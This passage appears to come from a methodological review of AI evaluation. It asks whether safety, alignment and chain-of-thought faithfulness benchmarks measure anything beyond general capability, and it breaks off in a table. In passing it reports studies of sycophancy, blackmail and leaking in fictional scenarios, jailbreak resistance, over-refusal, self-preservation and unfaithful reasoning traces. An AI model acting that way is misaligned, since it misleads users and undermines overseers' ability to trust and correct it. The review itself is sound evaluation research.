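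Researchers also use different rules for when to stop adding factors. One common rule keeps only the factors that are larger than those in random data. Ilić and Gignac needed one factor by this rule, but a model with one factor didn't reproduce their correlations well. Some tests were close to duplicates, such as two history tests that correlated 0.97. The fit became acceptable only after they added a factor for knowledge and reading and allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. A set of tests can therefore have only one large factor and still need a more complex model to explain all the correlations.

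Finally, the studies use different models. Burnell and colleagues had only 29, and they acknowledge that their solution fitted poorly by the usual standards. Krakauer finds that the first component of four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. The drop could mean that reasoning models have made capabilities more specialised, but it could also be chance, since four models are far too few to tell.

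### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns's claim that estimates of ability are often proxies for parameter count rests on 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. In a standard factor analysis, one factor dominated, and model size explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor, even though size was not an input to the analysis. Kearns then fitted a version in which size influences every factor and scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In this version, no single factor dominated, and three sizeable ones accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

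Kearns concludes that the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's study is best explained as a proxy for scale, but the results seem to support a weaker claim. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without model size, and it split the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of curve probably broke up the dominant factor. Size also explained less than half of that factor, and controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48.

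However, Hardy and colleagues find a strong and stable link between parameter count and the general factor. The link is much weaker for most of the factors specific to one benchmark. For example, the part of performance specific to an instruction-following benchmark depends almost entirely on how developers tuned the model.

Epoch AI gives two possible reasons why one dimension dominates. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that raising it improves performance on every task. Or they may have many unrelated abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for many abilities, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't produce exceptional results in advanced mathematics.

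Whether capability is one ability or many affects what a correlation with it means. If there are many abilities, a capability score partly reflects how much a developer invests in all of them. A well-funded developer might also spend more on making its models honest. An honesty metric would then correlate with capability even if neither influenced the other.

### Subtracting capability with a partial correlation

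The usual way to subtract capability is a partial correlation. Call the metric *M*, the outcome it should predict *Y*, and the capability score *C*. The partial correlation between *M* and *Y*, holding *C* constant, is:

r(*MY*·*C*) = (r(*MY*) − r(*MC*) × r(*YC*)) / √((1 − r(*MC*)²) × (1 − r(*YC*)²))

A partial correlation can be computed by predicting the metric from capability with a straight line, predicting the outcome the same way, and correlating the two sets of prediction errors. If the metric and the outcome are related only through capability, this correlation should be zero. A researcher who finds a value well above zero would normally conclude that the metric adds something beyond capability.

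Suppose the outcome is how often human reviewers catch a model's mistakes. The metric and the outcome each correlate 0.8 with true capability and are otherwise unrelated, so they correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. If researchers could observe true capability, the formula would give the right answer:

(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0 / 0.36 = 0

In practice they have only a capability score. If its reliability is 0.8, its correlation with the metric and with the outcome falls to 0.8 × √0.8, or 0.716. The correlation between the metric and the outcome stays at 0.64. The formula now gives:

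(0.64 − 0.716²) / (1 − 0.716²) = 0.128 / 0.488 = 0.26

The metric appears to predict how often reviewers catch mistakes "after controlling for capability". In fact the whole 0.26 comes from differences in capability that the score failed to capture. The less reliable the score, the more remains:

| Reliability of the capability score | Partial correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 0.10 |
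| 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 0.40 | 0.52 |

Two of these rows correspond to estimates by Ilić and Gignac. The general factor accounts for 94% of the variance in a total score from their 12 tests, but only 66% in a typical single test. Some of the remaining variance in a single test reflects skills particular to that test, but all of it has the same effect as random noise when a researcher uses the test to represent general capability. Controlling for accuracy on one benchmark could leave a meaningless partial correlation of nearly 0.4, while controlling for a broad capability score would leave about 0.1.

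### Why more data makes the problem worse

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses ice cream sales to illustrate the general problem. People buy more ice cream and swim more on hot days, so ice cream sales correlate with deaths in swimming pools. In simulated data for 120 days, the correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, only reduced it to 0.33. In 10,000 runs of the simulation, ice cream sales falsely appeared to predict drowning 92% of the time.

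A larger sample makes a false finding more likely here, although it normally protects against one. The leftover correlation is a real feature of the imperfect scores, so more data makes researchers more certain that it isn't zero. In the example with reviewers, the false correlation of 0.26 would usually not be statistically significant in a study of 20 models. It would be significant about half the time with just under 60 models, and almost always with several hundred.

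Researchers make a related mistake when they put two measures into one analysis, find that each predicts the outcome even after controlling for the other, and conclude that they measure different things. Suppose both measure the same ability with a reliability of 0.8, and this ability correlates 0.5 with the outcome. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 300 observations, researchers would wrongly declare the measures distinct more than 65% of the time.

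Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the relations between the underlying constructs and the measurement error at the same time. These work best when researchers have several measures of each construct. With only one, researchers can assume a range of reliabilities and see whether the conclusion changes. For a single capability score with reliability *R*, the corrected formula is:

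(*R* × r(*MY*) − r(*MC*) × r(*YC*)) / √((*R* − r(*MC*)²) × (*R* − r(*YC*)²))

With the true reliability of 0.8, this correctly gives zero for the example. If the researchers assume 0.9, they get 0.16 and may think the metric adds something. If they assume 0.7, they get −0.34 and may think it does harm. When a conclusion depends this heavily on the assumed reliability, researchers can't tell from the data whether the metric adds anything.

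Attempts to control for model size have the same problem. Parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training data and any later training. Some of the 0.48 correlation that remained between Kearns's tasks may therefore reflect scale.

### Which models are in the sample?

Correlations across models also depend on which models researchers include, and few are usually available. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 across ten models between their own cognitive tests and the average of 11 standard benchmarks. They argue that the tests still measure distinct abilities beyond general capability. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the tests could be fairly distinct from the benchmarks or almost interchangeable with them. Partial correlations are no more precise. An estimate of 0.26 from 20 models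 has an interval from about −0.22 to 0.64.

Large samples often contain less information than their size suggests. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, or merge several of them. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication. Ten variants of each of four base models may provide little more information than four models would, but standard formulas treat them as 40 independent cases. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates, partly by comparing the models' names. Their results barely changed when they kept more of the models, which suggests that duplicates didn't create the general factor, though duplicates can still make the estimates look more precise than they are.

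Two capability scores can rank thousands of models in a similar order overall but put different models at the top, where buyers and regulators pay most attention. Hardy and colleagues replaced the leaderboard's average with an estimate of the general factor that controls for who submitted each model and how they tuned it. The overall order remained similar (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

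Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of ability in the sample. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test, which raises correlations. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

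A narrow range of capability lowers the correlation instead. If a metric correlates 0.8 with capability across all models, the same metric correlates about 0.55 in a group whose capability varies half as much, and 0.32 in one where it varies a quarter as much. A developer who tests only leading models could therefore truthfully report a low correlation with capability for a metric that tracks it closely across a wider range. The capability score also becomes less reliable in a narrow group, because the real differences shrink while the errors don't. If its reliability is 0.8 across all models, it drops to 0.5 in the group whose capability varies half as much.

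If developers began training models to explain themselves clearly in the same years that capability rose, clarity and capability will correlate even if neither affects the other. Researchers can remove the time trend, as Krakauer did, but because release date is a rough measure of capability, this also removes some real differences in ability.

### What if capability causes good reasoning?

Even if researchers could measure capability perfectly in a large and varied sample of unrelated models, subtracting it would still be open to objection, because capability may be what makes the reasoning good. A model that is better at arithmetic makes fewer errors in its steps. Those steps are more valid, and a student who learns from them benefits whatever the cause. Holding capability constant removes this improvement as if it were a flaw in the metric.

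Good reasoning may also raise capability scores, since writing out valid steps may help a model reach the right answer. Controlling for capability would then remove one of the benefits of good reasoning. Correlations can't establish the direction of causation. Kearns describes model size as an upstream cause of capabilities, but warns that the analysis is purely observational and can't establish causes.

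A simple case shows how subtraction can change what a score means. Imagine that capability is the sum of two unrelated abilities, reasoning and knowledge, which vary equally across models. A metric measures reasoning perfectly. The best straight-line prediction of reasoning from capability is half of capability, so what remains after subtraction is:

reasoning − ½ × (reasoning + knowledge) = ½ × (reasoning − knowledge)

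The "capability-adjusted" metric now rewards models for knowing less. Of two models that reason equally well, the more ignorant one gets the higher score.

Similarly, the way capability was removed explains the negative average correlation in Krakauer's data. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, Krakauer finds that the ten remaining correlations average −0.24, with seven of them negative, and sees this as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general factor. But the benchmarks had almost equal weights, so removing the component is close to subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must then be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The negative average therefore isn't evidence of a trade-off between skills, though individual pairs may still be informative,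 since the two hardest benchmarks stayed positively correlated (0.59). To avoid this effect, researchers should leave a metric out of the capability score they compare it with.

Whether to subtract capability depends on what the metric is being used to decide. If a developer says that a new training method made its model's reasoning more faithful, it makes sense to subtract any gain that greater capability would have produced anyway. A hospital that wants to know whether doctors can rely on the steps a model writes has no reason to subtract anything, because it needs to know how often the steps are wrong. A model that makes fewer errors because it is more capable is still safer to rely on.

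## Do safety and reasoning benchmarks separate from general capability?

Many safety and reasoning benchmarks don't separate from general capability. In the first large comparison, about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, and in a later one, reasoning tests ranked models in much the same order as knowledge tests. The benchmarks that do separate mostly test what a model does when someone tempts or attacks it. There are exceptions to this pattern, though, and some correlations have changed as researchers added newer models.

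### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety, for example by advertising a truthfulness score that any larger model would have achieved. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how many benchmarks allow this.

They ran 26 open chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and reduced the results to one capability score per model, the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, after reversing some scores so that higher always meant safer. They also correlated the benchmarks with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate, and mostly got similar results.

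They give two correlations for comparison. The maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate 0.82, and capability benchmarks correlate 0.68 with one another on average. They treat anything below 0.40 as low. Their tables print correlations as percentages, so the 0.82 for ETHICS below appears there as 82.2%. That figure is not a share of variance, which would be 68%. Base models, in the last column, have had only their initial training on general text.

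| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable in everyday situations | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on social stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.31 |
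| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm to others in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| Sycophancy questions | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 | −0.66 |

GPQA is on the list because researchers use it to study how people might oversee models that know more than they do.

The capability benchmarks themselves correlate 0.83 on average with the capability score, partly because each one contributes to it. The lowest correlation is 0.62, for the mathematics benchmark MATH. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlate with general capability about as strongly as the benchmarks used to calculate it, and more strongly than MATH does.

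The 0.40 cutoff is much less secure. With 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.68, so a benchmark below the cutoff could correlate with capability as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with one another. Eight of the 26 models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so even this interval is probably too narrow.

A benchmark's correlation with capability can also depend on the type of model tested. On ambiguous BBQ questions, more capable base models did better, but more capable chat models did worse. HarmBench measures how often a model resists requests for harmful help. When the requests came inside human-written jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards), the correlation between capability and resistance was −0.79 for base models and −0.31 for chat models. Capability probably mattered less for chat models because developers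 usually train them to refuse such requests.

The correlation with capability also depends on the scoring rule. For TruthfulQA, it is 0.81 in the multiple-choice form but 0.33 when chat models write their own answers and a judge marks only whether they are true. A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to comment, and a weak model can do that as well as a strong one. The correlation rises to 0.73 if the answer must also be informative.

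Ren and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict from a benchmark's description whether it will track capability. For example, researchers have justified two kinds of robustness test, ANLI and GCG, with similar arguments. ANLI uses questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, and its scores have a correlation of 0.82 with capability. GCG adds an automatically optimised string of characters to a harmful request, and its scores have a correlation of −0.28 with capability.

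### Knowing a norm and following it

Ren and colleagues suggest one explanation for the spread among tests of machine ethics. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, which is a matter of knowledge. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy questions test what the model tends to do. A more capable model knows more about moral norms because it knows more about most things, but it may not act on them. For example, a chatbot can describe flattery as dishonest and still tell a user that a bad business plan is good.

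They also warn that intuitive distinctions like this one "should never be relied upon or taken seriously", especially without empirical testing. Their appendix contains counterexamples. The part of ETHICS about duties is a knowledge test like the rest, but it correlates only 0.39 with capability in chat models. IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys simple instructions such as a word limit, tests behaviour but correlates 0.58. TruthfulQA is hard to classify because it measures a tendency to repeat popular falsehoods, but a model has to know the truth to avoid them.

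The distinction is more useful for making predictions. For reasoning traces, it implies that step validity, which takes skill, should track capability more closely than a model's tendency to mention a hint it used does.

### Are reasoning tests different from knowledge tests?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks with one another instead of with a capability score. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators meant it to measure. Seventeen benchmarks cover four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 cover seven safety concepts, such as refusal and bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median one, and another four whose scores depended on how models formatted their answers.

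If the labels are meaningful, two benchmarks with the same label should rank the models more similarly than two with different labels. But among capability benchmarks, excluding summarisation, the average rank correlation is the same whether or not two benchmarks share a label.

A second test uses the answers to individual questions, for the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong:

1. Pool all the models' answers to two benchmarks and hide a random fifth of them.
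2. Fit a formula of the same kind as the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and a difficulty for each question.
3. Fit the formula again, this time with a separate ability for each benchmark.
4. Compare how well the two versions predict the hidden answers.

Desai and colleagues score each version's predictions by AUC, the probability that the version assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. If allowing separate abilities hardly raises the AUC, one ability is enough to describe both benchmarks.

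| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Ethics and any capability concept | 0.012 |
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal and over-refusal | 0.010 |
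| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

The need for separate abilities is slightly weaker between a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark than between two reasoning benchmarks. Neither test provides evidence that the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" refer to different abilities.

Desai and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't account for the single dominant dimension of general ability. A large general factor would make reasoning and knowledge scores rise together even if each also measured something distinct, so comparing raw correlations could easily miss a small difference. They propose removing the first principal component from each benchmark in future work. That step would need care because it can create negative correlations by itself, as Krakauer's data showed.

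These benchmarks also score only final answers. On multiple-choice questions, the models could write at most five tokens, too few for a visible reasoning trace. The result therefore concerns accuracy on what people call reasoning questions and leaves open whether the quality of written steps differs from accuracy.

### Safety benchmarks that share a label

For refusal, bias and safety detection (spotting unsafe text), many correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label are close to zero or negative. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label is 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof of bad design, since a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts. But a good result on one bias benchmark gives little reason to expect a good result on another.

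Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. The average difference is only 0.04, so it is weak evidence that these benchmarks really measure capability.

Refusal (turning down harmful requests) and over-refusal (turning down harmless ones that look harmful) separate more than any other pair of concepts. With higher scores meaning better behaviour on both, they correlate −0.42 on average, so models that turn down more harmful requests tend to turn down more harmless ones too. Part of the large gain of 0.062 may come from this opposition, because a formula with one ability can't predict that a model will do better on one benchmark and worse on the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour to avoid this problem, but they don't mention doing so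 for over-refusal.

In a factor analysis of eight safety benchmarks, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) finds that refusal and over-refusal are two ends of one dimension, which it calls refusal strictness. HarmBench and another refusal benchmark are at one end and an over-refusal benchmark is at the other, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer could therefore raise a model's refusal score by making it refuse more harmless requests too, rather than by making it more capable.

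BBQ shows how a single benchmark can end up with the wrong label. Desai and colleagues suspected that its accuracy score measures reasoning more than bias, and tested this with a relabelling statistic:

average size of its correlations with reasoning benchmarks − average size of its correlations with other bias benchmarks

The result was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy behaves more like a reasoning test. This may be because bias and poor reasoning can lead to the same wrong answer. For example, one item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage, but a model could pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, passed the same check. It was closer to its own label than to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension by at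 least 0.52.

Ren and colleagues' figures suggest that the result depends on the type of BBQ question. In chat models, scores on ambiguous questions like the gym question correlate −0.37 with capability, while scores on questions where the passage supplies the answer correlate 0.77. Desai and colleagues average the two types. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark they found in the release materials for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

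### Does the scoring method matter more than the concept?

Desai and colleagues also tested for method effects by predicting how strongly pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks correlate, based on whether each pair shares a concept and whether it shares a scoring format. When they divided formats only into scoring by a model judge and everything else, the coefficient was 0.53 for shared format and −0.06 for shared concept, so shared format predicted the correlations and shared concept added nothing.

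The design makes this hard to interpret because format and concept nearly coincide. A judge scores all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others. The coefficients would look much the same if refusal simply differed from reasoning and comprehension, while those two were alike. The exception, a multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, is informative because it groups with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the judge-scored refusal tests.

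Their comparison of bias scores is cleaner. Gender bias and racial bias scores from the same benchmark correlate far more strongly than gender bias scores from two different benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.72. This is a strong method effect. A faithfulness score and a step validity score could likewise agree because they come from the same judge.

### Is alignment a single factor?

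Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, directly tested the tendencies of 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as protecting privacy, accepting correction and resisting flattery. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it sticks to its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

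Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. Petrova and Burden compare this pattern to the general factor in human intelligence. Self-preservation was the exception, correlating −0.11 with the general factor across behaviours. Petrova and Burden see a possible tension between self-preservation and the rest of alignment, but with 24 models the confidence interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the two may be unrelated.

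They then checked whether the factor just reflects capability. Across 19 models, it correlated 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Squaring this gives 52%, so they report that capability leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained. To find the 95% interval, we convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, add and subtract the margin, and convert back:

½ × ln(1.72 / 0.28) = 0.908

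0.908 ± 1.96 / √(19 − 3) = 0.418 to 1.398

which corresponds to correlations from 0.39 to 0.88. The unexplained share could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 84%. "Half unexplained" is the middle of a very wide range, and the data fit both a factor that is mostly capability and one that has little to do with it.

Some of the unexplained share is also measurement error. Petrova and Burden estimate the internal consistency of their scores at 0.98. If the Epoch index had a reliability of 0.90, the corrected correlation would be 0.77 and the unexplained share would fall to 41%.

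The remainder may not be alignment either. One judge scored all 37 behaviours, so a bias toward a model's manner could have raised all of that model's scores, as may have happened with the classmates in Campbell and Fiske's example. In a check on 50 scenarios, the judge's scores correlated 0.84 with people's, but the judge and the people rarely agreed on which specific failures occurred (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that developers may apply similar training to all these behaviours.

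Their result still counts against a simple rule that tendencies are independent of capability. All 37 behaviours are tendencies, but the factor behind them correlates with capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with one another. Individual behaviours may differ. Petrova and Burden note that honesty, as measured by the MASK benchmark, doesn't rise with capability.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors in models' estimated abilities on eight safety benchmarks, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They analysed the 134 models, out of 192, that had a valid score on every question. The three factors explained 77% of the variance, while a single factor explained 47% and fitted poorly. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).

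The two studies may disagree partly because they scored models differently. Petrova and Burden used the same judge throughout, which favours one factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used whatever scorer each benchmark prescribes, which can create extra factors. Their contextual harm factor rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching. AdvBench, like HarmBench, is meant to measure refusal of harmful requests, so this third factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

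### Do the results hold for newer models?

Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for 27 models from before October 2024 and 26 from after. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups. Reasoning and knowledge were no easier to tell apart in the newer group, and BBQ accuracy looked slightly more like a reasoning test (0.18, versus 0.12 in the older group). The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal was weaker in the newer group (−0.30, versus −0.51), which may mean developers have become better at training models to refuse selectively.

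*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and used the average score on two knowledge benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, to represent capability.

In R-Judge, one of their safety benchmarks, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. F1 has a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that the model correctly labels safe has a correlation of only 0.16. The same answers can therefore look closely tied to capability or almost independent of it, depending on the metric. Another problem with F1 is that a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher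 than five of the 21 models.

Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Across 18 models, the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model passed had almost no correlation (0.02) with its safety on AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. With only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing to do harm. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

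A similar shift appeared in tests of whether models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). Among 40 models, including newer ones, the correlation was −0.16. The interval for the change includes zero, so the shift could be chance, but the weaker correlation gives little support to the idea that capability reliably makes this behaviour worse.

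Wang and colleagues' best evidence for a safety property distinct from capability comes from two tests of harmful compliance. With knowledge scores held constant, AgentHarm correlated 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Partial correlations often still reflect some capability, but that is a smaller worry here because the knowledge scores barely correlated with the jailbreak test (0.08). The two tests measure something in common, though Wang and colleagues note that it is compliance with harmful requests, not safety in general.

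### Does a strong negative correlation count as separation?

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. A model gets a better safety score by answering fewer of them correctly. Ren and colleagues found that this score had correlations with capability between −0.81 and −0.88, and concluded that such benchmarks are generally not prone to safetywashing. Desai and colleagues follow Rönkkö and Cho in judging distinctness by the absolute value of a correlation. By that standard, WMDP is one of the benchmarks least distinct from capability in Ren and colleagues' study.

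Both positions are reasonable because they concern different risks. The correlation's sign shows whether a developer can improve its score just by building a larger model, and with WMDP it can't. The size shows how much the score adds to what we already know from capability. At a correlation of −0.88, capability leaves 23% of the variance in scores unexplained, and that includes error.

Weak models also have an advantage on benchmarks that correlate negatively with capability. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused more often, or tried and failed.

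WMDP is more useful for comparing versions of one model. If a developer removes a model's dangerous knowledge and leaves its other abilities intact, its WMDP accuracy should drop but its capability score shouldn't. The correlation across different models doesn't affect that comparison. But accuracy can also drop because the model refuses to answer. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions they gave it, so its low accuracy must be partly due to refusals.

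### Can a benchmark that tracks capability still measure safety?

Ren and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what a high correlation with capability means. When describing their method, they write that it indicates a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". Later they acknowledge that a benchmark may measure a real safety property and still correlate highly with capability, in which case the property will probably improve as models become more capable. The second position is easier to defend, because if more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users really are better informed.

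On that reading, their argument is about where safety researchers should spend their time. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post that accompanies the paper, advises readers to "focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale". They also want developers to stop claiming credit for safety gains that any larger model would have brought. They doubt that norms like comparing safety methods only on the same model will prevent these claims, because researchers have often ignored such norms once a benchmark became popular.

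The advice holds only if the correlation lasts. Ren and colleagues measured it across existing models, and other results show that such correlations can change with training or with the choice of models. A developer that stopped checking truthfulness because it had always risen with capability might not notice if a new training method reversed the trend. A property can also improve with scale and still fall short of what a particular use requires.

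*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives another reason why a correlation can't settle the question. Safety depends on who uses a system and in what setting. Accuracy in chemistry makes a model safer when a student asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and less safe when someone wants to make a poison, but its correlation with capability is the same in both cases.

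A benchmark that is somewhat correlated with capability can still reveal differences between equally capable models. Wang and colleagues compared developers with at least three models each, after adjusting for knowledge scores. The developer accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and 57% in the jailbreak test. A buyer who dismissed the jailbreak test because it correlated 0.34 with capability in the same expanded set of models would have missed these large differences between developers. The comparison doesn't establish what causes the differences, and it includes only a few models from each developer.

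## Do faithfulness scores separate from accuracy?

Faithfulness scores are only partly separate from accuracy, and how much depends on the kind of test. One influential early score counts how often writing a trace changes a model's answer. This score is mathematically tied to accuracy, because a model that is right both with and without a trace gives the same answer twice. Scores that count how often a model mentions a planted hint have no such built-in link, though they still correlated about 0.7 with accuracy among 12 open models. More accurate models look less faithful on the first kind of score but more faithful on the second.

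### Does the trace change the answer?

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models rely on the reasoning traces they write. The researchers cut a trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer, or inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the reasoning might be post-hoc, meaning the model wrote it after its answer was settled.

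For a model with 175 billion parameters, the trace changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but fewer than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues also found that replacing the trace with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain why traces help. Rewording the trace made little difference, which suggests that the useful information isn't hidden in the phrasing.

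To compare models of different sizes, they used a cheaper measure:

unfaithfulness = questions with the same answer with and without a trace / all questions

On six of eight benchmarks, the most faithful model by this measure had 13 billion parameters, and both smaller and larger models changed their answers less often. On addition problems, answers changed less often with larger models and easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to produce faithful traces on a given task. They suggested that people who need faithful explanations might have to choose a less capable model.

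That would be bad advice if the score measured something else. A model that can solve the pens problem without a trace will answer 69 both with no trace and after writing two correct steps. In the second case it may well have used those steps, but the test can't show whether it did. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that they had no independent access to the model's real reasoning to check against.

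### Correcting for a favourite letter

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of open models, Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and Pythia. In the Pythia models, unfaithfulness followed a similar V as size increased, with its lowest point at 1 billion parameters. In Llama 2, unfaithfulness rose with size, starting from the smallest model (7 billion parameters).

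The smallest Pythia model illustrates the problem with the left side of the V. On ARC-Easy, one of the science benchmarks, it gave the same answer with and without a reasoning trace every time, yet only 23% of its answers were right. It also scored 100% on TruthfulQA without a trace when the options were in their original order, which always puts the right answer at A. When Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, its score fell to 26%. The model was choosing A regardless of the question, so its unchanged answers were not evidence about its reasoning.

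To correct for this, they measured how often a model picks the same letter when it answers twice without a trace, with the options shuffled the second time. They then divided by that figure:

*N* = questions with the same letter before and after shuffling / all questions

normalised unfaithfulness = unfaithfulness / *N*

The correction flattened most of the V in the Pythia models and exposed a close relation between unfaithfulness and accuracy. A linear fit on accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in unfaithfulness before the correction and 74% after it. An alternative correction, which orders the options differently with and without a trace, raised this to 86%. Bentham and colleagues advise against using the rate of changed answers to assess faithfulness.

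The two sides of the V probably have different causes. On ARC-Easy, agreement between Pythia's two sets of answers falls from 100% at 70 million parameters to 32% at 1.4 billion, while accuracy never exceeds 29%. Agreement falls because the preference for one answer letter fades. In Llama 2, agreement rises from 76% at 7 billion parameters to 92% at 70 billion, and accuracy with a trace rises from 73% to 92%. Bentham and colleagues couldn't run Anthropic's models from the original experiment, so the small ones may not have had the same preference.

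### Why the corrected score follows accuracy

A hypothetical example, not from Bentham and colleagues' paper, shows how the relation can arise. In it, the models' answers don't depend on their traces at all. Each model always answers a share *p* of four-option questions correctly and picks an option at random for the rest, with a new random pick each time.

Its accuracy is the questions it knows plus a quarter of the rest:

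accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)/4

Its answers with and without a trace agree on everything it knows, and two independent guesses match a quarter of the time:

agreement = *p* + (1 − *p*)/4

After a shuffle, a known answer lands on its old letter a quarter of the time, and a guess repeats its letter equally often. So *N* is 1/4, and the normalised score is:

(*p* + (1 − *p*)/4) / (1/4) = 1 + 3*p* = 4 × accuracy

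| Invented model | Accuracy | Agreement | *N* | Normalised score |
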